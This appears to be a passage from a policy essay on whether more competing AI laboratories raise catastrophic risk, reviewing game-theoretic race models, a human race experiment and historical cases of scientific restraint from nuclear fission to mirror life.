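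All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so it gains ε*es*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, and so loses less by cutting safety.

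In the third case, each team knows only its own capability and chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A very capable team takes more care because it can expect to win without taking risks, while a weak team can win only if all the others are even weaker.

The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from these formulas, in two situations. In the first, skimping on safety is a good way to get ahead and the teams are bitter rivals. In the second, capability matters much more and the teams mind losing only half as much.

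| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, μ = 5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

The rule that more teams are more dangerous has one exception. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a lot, five teams are safer than two. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

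This exception is unlikely to apply to a split. Armstrong and colleagues point out that dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams forgot each other's capabilities. Researchers who leave a laboratory know roughly how good it is, at least for the first year or so, and many still have friends there.

The table also illustrates a more surprising result, that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all the teams learn that two of them are nearly level, those two have a strong reason to cut corners. But full knowledge is not always the most dangerous case. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if every team knows all the capabilities.

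### It matters who splits

The formulas for *n* teams are a poor guide to what happens when a team splits. They assume that each team's capability is drawn separately from the same range, but the effect of a split depends on which team is divided.

Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and each knows the other's capability. The lead is 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. The table shows how several hypothetical splits would affect that risk.

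| What happens | Capabilities afterwards | Lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.3 | 70% |
| The leader breaks into two equal teams | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0 | 100% |
| The follower breaks into two equal teams | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Some of the leader's staff join the follower | 0.85, 0.7 | 0.15 | 85% |
| Some of the leader's staff start a small laboratory | 0.85, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |

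Three of these events produce a third team, but the risk after them ranges from 50 to 100 per cent. In the fourth, the number of teams stays at two, but the risk still rises. The small laboratory in the last row is too far behind to overtake anyone, so it doesn't affect the risk by itself. The risk rises slightly there only because the leader has lost some good people.

By this measure, the founding of Anthropic was a far more dangerous split than the founding of most neolabs. The same arithmetic weakens the advice in *Racing to the Precipice* to encourage teams to merge. If the two small followers in the third row merged back into one team with a capability of 0.6, the risk would rise from 50 to 70 per cent. Mergers reduce the risk when they lengthen the leader's lead, but a merger between followers may shorten it.

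### Whether a tiny lead decides everything

The 100 per cent in the table is suspicious, since it doesn't depend on the teams being bitter rivals. Two equally capable teams that only slightly preferred to win would still abandon every precaution, because the team with the higher score is certain to win, however small its lead. Each team can therefore always gain by being slightly less careful than the other, until neither has any safety left to cut.

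Emery-Xu, Park and Trager think that real races are less clear-cut, because luck plays a part and a team can have the right idea but fail to use it. They cite Soviet scientists who discovered that graphite could slow neutrons, as Enrico Fermi did in the United States, but did not apply this to their nuclear programme. They also note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety, which Armstrong and colleagues' model would not predict.

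In their version of the model, a number called decisiveness controls how much a better score improves a team's chance of winning. At zero, each team is equally likely to win whatever it does. As decisiveness rises, the team with the better score wins more reliably, until the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

At low decisiveness the race is perfectly safe, because cutting corners adds risk and gains a team very little. Risk almost always increases as the race becomes more decisive. The result about information also changes. Keeping capabilities secret is more dangerous than disclosing them until the race becomes highly decisive, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. This is some reason to welcome openness between laboratories, at least while nobody is sure which research will pay off.

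Emery-Xu and colleagues consider only two teams, but a short calculation extends the idea to more. It assumes *n* equally capable bitter rivals in a race where a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by *m* × (1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*) × ε. This is a standard way to describe a contest that involves luck, and *m* is the contest's decisiveness. Winning is worth *s*, and the loss from the cut is ε/*n*, as before. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *n*/(*m*(*n* − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

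When *m* = 4, a team with a score 0.1 higher than its only rival's has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Two equal teams then run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, compared with 100 per cent if the higher-scoring team always won. The risk is 63 per cent with three equal teams and 69 per cent with five. It rises little after that, and going from twelve teams to thirteen adds only about 0.2 percentage points.

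If there are already a dozen laboratories, a newcomer might do little to make the others less careful, even if it is as good as the best of them. Most of the loss of care comes from the first serious rival. This considers only the pressure to cut corners, not the extra chance of an accident or a mistaken release.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a laboratory in second place may have an AI dangerous enough to cause one. They find that this possibility has two opposite effects. Weak teams take more care, because their choices now matter even if they lose. But each team also relies more on the others' precautions and neglects its own, much as countries do with carbon emissions. The second effect is larger, so the race becomes more dangerous overall.

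### Sharing the prize

The teams could make winning less valuable instead of making the race less decisive. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by each company to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race then matters less to a company, because the winner keeps less and the rest goes to causes the loser may care about.

In the model, the promise has the same effect on safety as lower enmity. If companies give away a fraction τ of the prize, and regard those donations as *d* times as bad as a disaster, enmity is multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). Suppose the two rivals with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 promise half the prize, and *d* is 0.4. Enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, so the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.48 and the risk of disaster falls from 70 to 52 per cent.

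That is almost as good as having the follower split in two. But sharing half the prize would have no effect on two exactly equal teams in this model, because a lead of zero divided by any enmity is still zero. The winner might also break its promise to share, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such an AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings.

### Dividing resources or adding them

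Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as given. In two 2026 papers, companies instead choose how to spend their resources. The papers differ in a way that matters for a fragmented research community.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry whose companies share a fixed pool of resources. Each company can spend its share on safety or on speed, and spending on speed makes it more likely to reach AGI first. Adding companies to this model resembles splitting up existing ones, at least at first, because the same researchers and chips are spread across more companies. They find that fragmentation shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

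They also find that once the number of companies exceeds a critical level, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an interview with her university's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The same critical number determines whether giving companies more resources helps. More resources always make AGI arrive sooner. When there are fewer competitors than the critical number, they can also make AGI safer, because companies spend some of the extra on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Restricting laboratories' computing power could backfire if there were only a few of them.

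*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models each new laboratory as having its own computing power, so it describes newcomers with fresh money better than a split. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy every laboratory's value. Each one therefore gets the full benefit of moving faster but considers only part of the danger it creates.

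Gan fits the model to an AI Futures Project scenario in which three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions, and the rest of the table shows how the model's results change from this baseline.

| Arrangement in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
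|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, with a head start counting half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three laboratories, with no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common speed rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

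In Gan's model, the number of laboratories matters, but the reward for arriving first matters at least as much. Going from three laboratories to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. Halving the importance of a head start lowers it by 26 points without closing any laboratory, and a common speed rule lowers it by 69 points.

The risk levels off at four laboratories partly because Gan reserves 5 per cent of each laboratory's computing power for safety, and by then they are already using the other 95 per cent for research. He also assumes that the danger from the whole industry stays the same at a given pace, however many laboratories there are, which isolates the effect of competition on their behaviour. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed danger, the reward for speed stops growing after three laboratories, and they may slow down a little as more join. The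 total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

The two papers disagree about whether one careful company can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors should respond to a convincing promise of caution by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a laboratory keeps without it, where *N* is the number of laboratories. That multiple is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three and 15 for five. If the prize is worth less than that, the rivals speed up. A laboratory would therefore find it harder to lead by example when it has more rivals.

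Companies may stop completely if they can monitor each other closely, as in the model that Clark summarised. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when monitoring is poor and the danger is high compared with profits, companies may instead end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will quit first.

### When one careless team is enough

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, only the top two teams matter. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to consider the rest. In its model, all teams are equally able, and each either follows safety procedures or ignores them. Careful teams give up some of their payoff and move at a speed of 1. Careless teams move faster, for example at 1.5, but may have a setback that wipes out all their gains. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy has earned more.

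When the final prize is large and close, the teams as a group do better if everyone is careful once the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent. But with two teams, careful behaviour spreads through copying only when the risk exceeds 78 per cent. Between those figures, carelessness spreads even though every team would be better off if all were careful.

More teams widen this gap. For *N* teams, the second threshold is 1 − 1/(1.5 × *N* × *H*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. It is 94 per cent with five teams and 98 per cent with twelve. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless team, which then wins the prize. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the careless team here is chasing a prize and may have judged the risk correctly. The thresholds are the same when a setback also hurts the careful teams.

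As with the curse, a neolab that is far behind doesn't count towards *N*. Companies also don't all compete equally with each other, whereas these teams do. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same teams into networks where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Carelessness became less common under almost all the conditions tested. It hardly changed when every team had the same number of competitors, so the drop came from some teams having more competitors than others.

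That should be mildly reassuring, because the AI industry has a few very large companies and many small ones. It also suggests that regulators could influence the whole field by concentrating on the best-connected companies. But the result depends on teams copying successful competitors, and a small laboratory may lack the resources to copy a large company's caution, even if it admires it.

The conclusion also reverses if the prize is very far off. Han and colleagues find that teams then care more about steady income than about winning, and most of them are careful. When the teams' behavior differs from what would be best for them as a group, they are being too cautious. That judgment counts only the teams' own payoffs, so it would not reassure members of the public worried about a disaster.

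### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race on people. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company developing a technology and competed with one other participant. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

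Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and participants who tied split it. But a winner could lose everything in a setback, and the chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe. For winners who had played Unsafe in every round, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on their group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices, and it did not.

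They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants responded to their opponent's last move. Among those who had just played Safe in a roughly level race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less careful, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. If falling behind had no effect, a result at least this strong would turn up by chance just under 5 per cent of the time. The result was no longer statistically significant when the analysis left out how each participant had played in the first round. Among participants who had just played Unsafe themselves, the pattern disappeared and may have reversed.

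These results came from searching the data after the main predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them. They are also correlations. A participant's choice in one round depends on everything both players did earlier, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the opponent's last move as the cause.

The rules may explain some of the risk-taking. Take a nine-round race in which the maximum risk is 90 per cent. Two people who always play Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, he wins by half a step with a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. Such a large reward for a tiny lead is also a feature of Armstrong and colleagues' model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found it unrealistic. People might be more careful if second place paid reasonably well.

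Earlier research on contests found a similar pattern. Fernández Domingos and Han cite experiments in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. But the effect varied with the rules of the contest and who took part, so it may be weaker or stronger among AI companies.

### How far the experiment applies to AI companies

Every participant had exactly one opponent, so the experiment can't show whether people with five rivals take less care than people with one. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version of the game for more than two companies, but language models play it. They adopt more extreme strategies than people do, so they aren't good stand-ins for a company's managers.

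The participants also saw everything their opponents did, including how much risk they had built up. A laboratory usually can't tell how carefully a rival is testing its next model. It may hear rumours, assume the worst and respond to carelessness that never happened, or it may not notice real carelessness until after an accident.

The other differences could make companies either less careful than the participants or more careful. Only the person who took the risks could suffer a setback in the experiment, while a disaster caused by AI could hurt everyone. That might make companies less careful, since most of the harm would fall on other people. But companies also have regulators, reputations, and employees who can resign in protest, and their managers have months to think about decisions that the participants had to make within two minutes.

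Players' response to their opponent's last move is probably the result most likely to carry over to AI companies, because it doesn't depend much on the size of the prize and similar behaviour is common in other repeated games. If companies behave the same way, a new laboratory could do a lot of harm by being openly careless, even if it is one of many. A careful one might make its rivals slightly more careful, but only if they could see what it was doing.

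## How other sciences agreed on safety limits, and when they failed

Scientists in other fields have sometimes agreed to hold back dangerous work. An attempt in 1939 failed because a single laboratory refused, but in 1974 laboratories all over the world followed an appeal to hold back until they agreed on rules. In these cases, the number of groups mattered less than whether anyone could reach all of them and what they lost by complying. Models of an AI race, by contrast, suggest that such restraint should be hard, and harder still when many groups have to agree.

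### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, they could split more atoms, and the chain reaction might be used to generate power or destroy a city. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results to themselves. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs what happened next from private papers and interviews.

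Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying that secrecy might become necessary and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on it. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

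Only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and it had found the same thing. Fermi still disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view, so the group asked *Physical Review* to hold its papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris and asked the French to delay theirs too. Under the plan, authors would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them yet. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and a second American group, in Washington, promised to cooperate.

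The French refused within about a week. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted everyone would keep such an unusual pact, and they might struggle to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. As far as they knew, the only people behind the plan were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi had written to them about it. Fermi did write to Joliot two days after Szilard's first letter, but only to say that he was working on fission too and to ask a favour for another refugee.

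On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

A year later, with Europe at war, a similar plan worked. Szilard held back a paper, and Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement incorrectly, abandoned carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of.

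Still, in June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a paper on the first step towards making plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. The two Berkeley physicists who wrote it had not noticed the connection with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had just joined a National Academy of Sciences committee, persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised that authors would eventually get credit from the original date. Within weeks he had stopped all sensitive publication on fission in the United States, with no help from the government.

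The war made physicists more willing to cooperate, but Breit's plan was also easier to enforce, because an American who wanted to break it in 1940 needed an editor's help. Joliot could end the 1939 pact just by mailing a paper to *Nature*.

However, Breit restricted only publication. American physicists continued the research, and the United States dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki five years later. For AI, this is a better precedent for protecting a laboratory's secrets than for persuading it to stop its research.

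### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment that could put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned him to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Berg asked other scientists what they thought and postponed that part of the work.

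Joining DNA soon became much easier because researchers found an enzyme that cuts it and leaves sticky ends. At a conference in June 1973, scientists who had just heard about the technique voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study its dangers. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. In July they asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

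The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, some 60 of them from 12 other countries, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace it. On the last morning they agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards that depended on the danger, but that some experiments should still wait. Four or five people voted against, including James Watson, who had helped to call the moratorium. The next day a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the agreement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. Nobody loosened the rules much until the end of 1978.

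Several things made this easier than the plan of 1939. Berg and his colleagues were giving up experiments in their own field, so nobody could easily dismiss them as outsiders. They asked for a short pause in a few kinds of work. The NIH funded many of the American laboratories and some of the European ones, and scientists who depended on its grants had good reason to follow its rules.

The scientists also feared what would happen if they failed to agree. The evening before the vote, lawyers told them about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this "stiffened their resolve to close ranks".

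The episode is good evidence that scientists can comply with a limit, but much weaker evidence that this limit prevented any harm. None of the feared accidents had happened by 1991, though that may be because the experiments were less dangerous than people thought. By 1977 scientists no longer seriously feared that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium would turn into a dangerous germ.

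### Bird flu, 2012

In late 2011 news spread that two teams had altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it could pass between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported that in December 2011 the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to print only the main conclusions and leave out details that could help someone repeat the work.

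In *Pause on avian flu transmission research*, published in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day halt to this work. The chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board had promoted the idea together with the two team leaders, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

The researchers extended their pause on H5N1 transmission studies, and it lasted about a year. By October, three of them wanted to restart in countries where regulators had approved the work. Their paper, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012), noted that Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced version of the second-highest level of laboratory security, while Canada required the highest. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, the letter that ended the pause,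 argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because a similar virus might emerge in nature anyway.

The signatories seem to have kept their promise, but it was easy to keep. The two teams had already done the disputed experiments, and both published the details during the pause. The researchers who wanted to continue also decided when to resume. The pause gave them time to win an argument about their work and probably did little to limit the danger.

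Governments went further than the researchers had. The United States stopped funding some work of this kind from 2014 to 2017. In July 2026 it barred federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly, research that could make a germ more harmful. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). According to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

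A broad ban can also stop safer work. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says that the government will keep 40 projects suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, worries that the vague wording could make the policy too lax or too strict.

### Gene-edited babies, 2018

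In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their children.

Leading scientists had already rejected this. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies complicated this norm by concluding that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, though it did not give permission for any.

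Many laboratories could edit an embryo, and fertility clinics all over the world could start a pregnancy with it. Chinese investigators later found that He Jiankui had raised his own money, avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval. Eight couples had joined the experiment, and a third edited child was born after the twins. Several American scientists knew something of his plans in advance. Some objected privately, but none stopped him or warned the public.

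A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of human embryos, to three years in prison in December 2019. The sentence may deter others, but it could not undo the edits. Because he also hoped to become famous as a pioneer, complying with the limits would have meant giving up what he wanted.

### Mirror life since 2024

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to stop it from spreading through people, animals and plants.

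In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to researchers who wanted to make mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Kate Adamala, one of the four lead investigators on the American grant, later changed her mind. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic and that nobody should create them. Several of them had previously seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to the Straits Times article *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

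The norm has gained support since then. Several American funders have refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. According to Wain-Hobson, a footnote in the July 2026 US policy extends its ban to mirror organisms. But 虎嗅网 reports that as of September, no government had passed a law against them. Scientists met in Singapore that month to discuss what to do next.

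Ireland reports that the people who wrote the warning did not believe anyone was actively trying to build a mirror bacterium. However, a RAND strategy for preventing mirror life, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a working mirror cell. Both could be true, since a laboratory can have a goal it cannot yet pursue.

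The harder disagreement is over where to draw the line. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that builds proteins in a cell, could help companies make long-lasting drugs, but it could also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025) reports that Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to build a mirror ribosome. He considers a broad moratorium on early research premature, as Ornes reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Adamala thinks ordinary biology could provide all the same benefits. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms in Texas, doubts the danger itself. He says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would compete badly with natural ones.

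It is easy to promise not to build something that is still out of reach. The warning put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, but progress may be faster. In July 2026 researchers announced SpudCell, a step towards a fully synthetic cell that could feed, grow and copy itself, according to Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026). In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, who co-wrote the warning, said he could imagine a drug company one day promising to keep its mirror life safely contained. The norm against building mirror life will be much harder to maintain if that company expects to profit from it.

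### What the agreements that held had in common

The table treats fission as two attempts, because one failed and the other largely succeeded.

| Attempt | Who could do the work | Who could notice a breach | Who held the money | Cost of complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A handful of groups | Readers, after publication | No single funder | Credit, and perhaps funding | Failed within weeks |
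| Fission, 1940 | Several American groups | Editors, before publication | No single funder | Delayed credit | Stopped publication, but not research |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Laboratories in many countries | Colleagues and funders | NIH, for many of them | A short delay, then stricter safeguards | Held |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Two teams had done it | Regulators, funders and journals | US government, for both teams | About a year's delay | Held until the researchers ended it |
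| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Many laboratories working with clinics | Clinic staff and people he told | He raised his own | The fame of being first | Broken |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Nobody yet | Funders and colleagues | Mostly public funders | Very little so far | Holding |

The 1939 effort failed even though the physicists involved were few and some were close friends. Their small number helped Szilard contact them quickly, but a single publication was enough to ruin the plan. The recombinant DNA moratorium could have survived an early experiment by one laboratory, provided that nothing dangerous escaped. Having a small community therefore helps less when one breach is enough to do the damage, as with the release of a dangerous model's weights.

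A common funder seems to help more, although Breit managed without one. Journal editors served the same purpose for him, because physicists needed them to publish. Researchers could not easily work around the NIH or the editors, whereas He Jiankui needed neither a common funder nor a journal until after the babies were born.

Even a powerful funder can fail to enforce safety rules if it can't see what researchers do. Before the moratorium, an NIH scientist named Andrew Lewis worried about some hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted from him. The NIH began to require a signed promise to take precautions before it shared the viruses. Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers broke the promise. They did so even though they belonged to a fairly small community, many of them probably depended on NIH money, and the precautions were a small burden compared with giving up the research.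 The NIH presumably had little way to check what laboratories did with the samples.

The most consistent part of the pattern is that scientists gave up little by complying. This may also explain why they can be strict about one danger and relaxed about another. The microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall reject mirror organisms but have defended gain-of-function research. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson (2026) argues that their own test should lead them to reject some of that research too. Virologists already have laboratories and careers that depend on gain-of-function work, while nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium. But Imperiale and Casadevall could also reasonably think that a mirror organism would be much more dangerous than an altered virus.

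Scientists have mostly agreed to limits when they had little to lose. The main exception is the 1940 agreement to withhold fission papers. Young physicists needed publications to make their names, and Szilard had suggested paying them to hold back. Breit's promise of credit from the original date probably helped, but fear of a German bomb did more. Scientists will sometimes give up a lot if they think the danger is close and real.

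### What carries over to AI

An obvious objection is that these sciences had little money at stake. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* lists five conditions that allowed the mirror-life pause to hold. Scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, few people were involved, no country had tied its standing to getting there first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. AI clearly fails the conditions about commercial money and national rivalry, and it's doubtful that it meets the others.

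The historical cases mostly support this objection. Joliot's hopes for nuclear power were one reason he refused in 1939. Recombinant DNA also had some commercial promise, and scientists from Merck and General Electric attended Asilomar. But those companies were hoping for future products, and nobody at Asilomar had to tell investors that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would delay its main product.

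Successful attempts at restraint are also better recorded than failed ones. In 1935 Szilard proposed a secrecy agreement to physicists in Britain, who thought his ideas were unworkable and ignored him. People know about this only because he turned out to be right about chain reactions. Other scientists have presumably asked for restraint, got no answer and left no record. Successful pauses are rare. When bird flu researchers stopped their work in 2012, *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) identified only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, on recombinant DNA.

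The historical record can also undercount restraint, because a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea may leave no trace of it. Berg's decision in 1971 would probably be obscure if the moratorium had not followed. So these cases can't show how often such agreements work. They are more useful as evidence of how particular agreements held or broke, and some of that evidence remains valid despite both objections.

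The need for someone whom researchers can't easily work around applies best to AI, where larger profits make a voluntary promise harder to keep. Governments and the companies that supply computing power are the closest equivalents of Breit's editors. Researchers who leave one laboratory to found another usually still need both, so a split doesn't have to weaken this kind of control. Open-weight models are closer to CRISPR, because people who already have either one need much less from anyone else.

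Joliot's refusal is also relevant to laboratories that ask their rivals to slow down. Szilard had written to him about secrecy, but a letter from Fermi made the work sound like a race. A company sends a similarly mixed message when it calls for restraint while training its next model as fast as it can. Rivals have more reason to believe the company if the request comes from the people doing the work and the rivals can check that those people have stopped.

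Breit's way of compensating people is harder to copy. He could give a physicist credit later for a discovery made in 1940, but a company that delays a product may lose customers for good. Imposing the same delay on every company would reduce that loss, but the companies would have to trust one another or the government that imposed the delay.

Timing may be the most useful lesson from mirror life. Its opponents acted before anyone had a product to protect, and they started with a narrow request. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who wants a moratorium, told Ireland that a ban on work aimed directly at creating mirror life should be uncontroversial, even if people disagree about ribosomes. It's too late to act this early on AI as a whole, but laboratories could still agree to avoid a specific dangerous ability that none of them has built yet. They would reach that agreement more easily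 before one of them starts making money from the ability.

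## Whether rival AI laboratories can hold to common safety rules

AI companies have found it much easier to promise to test a model than to promise to stop building one. Since 2023 they have signed several joint pledges, and many have published the safety policies they promised. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise, so it no longer has to hold back a dangerous model if a rival is close behind. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI still delayed some of their work, and each asked for rules that would also bind its rivals.

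### Pledges since 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary pledges to the White House, and nine more joined over the next year or so. They promised to test models before release, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. The pledges did not require a company to hold back a model that turned out to be dangerous.

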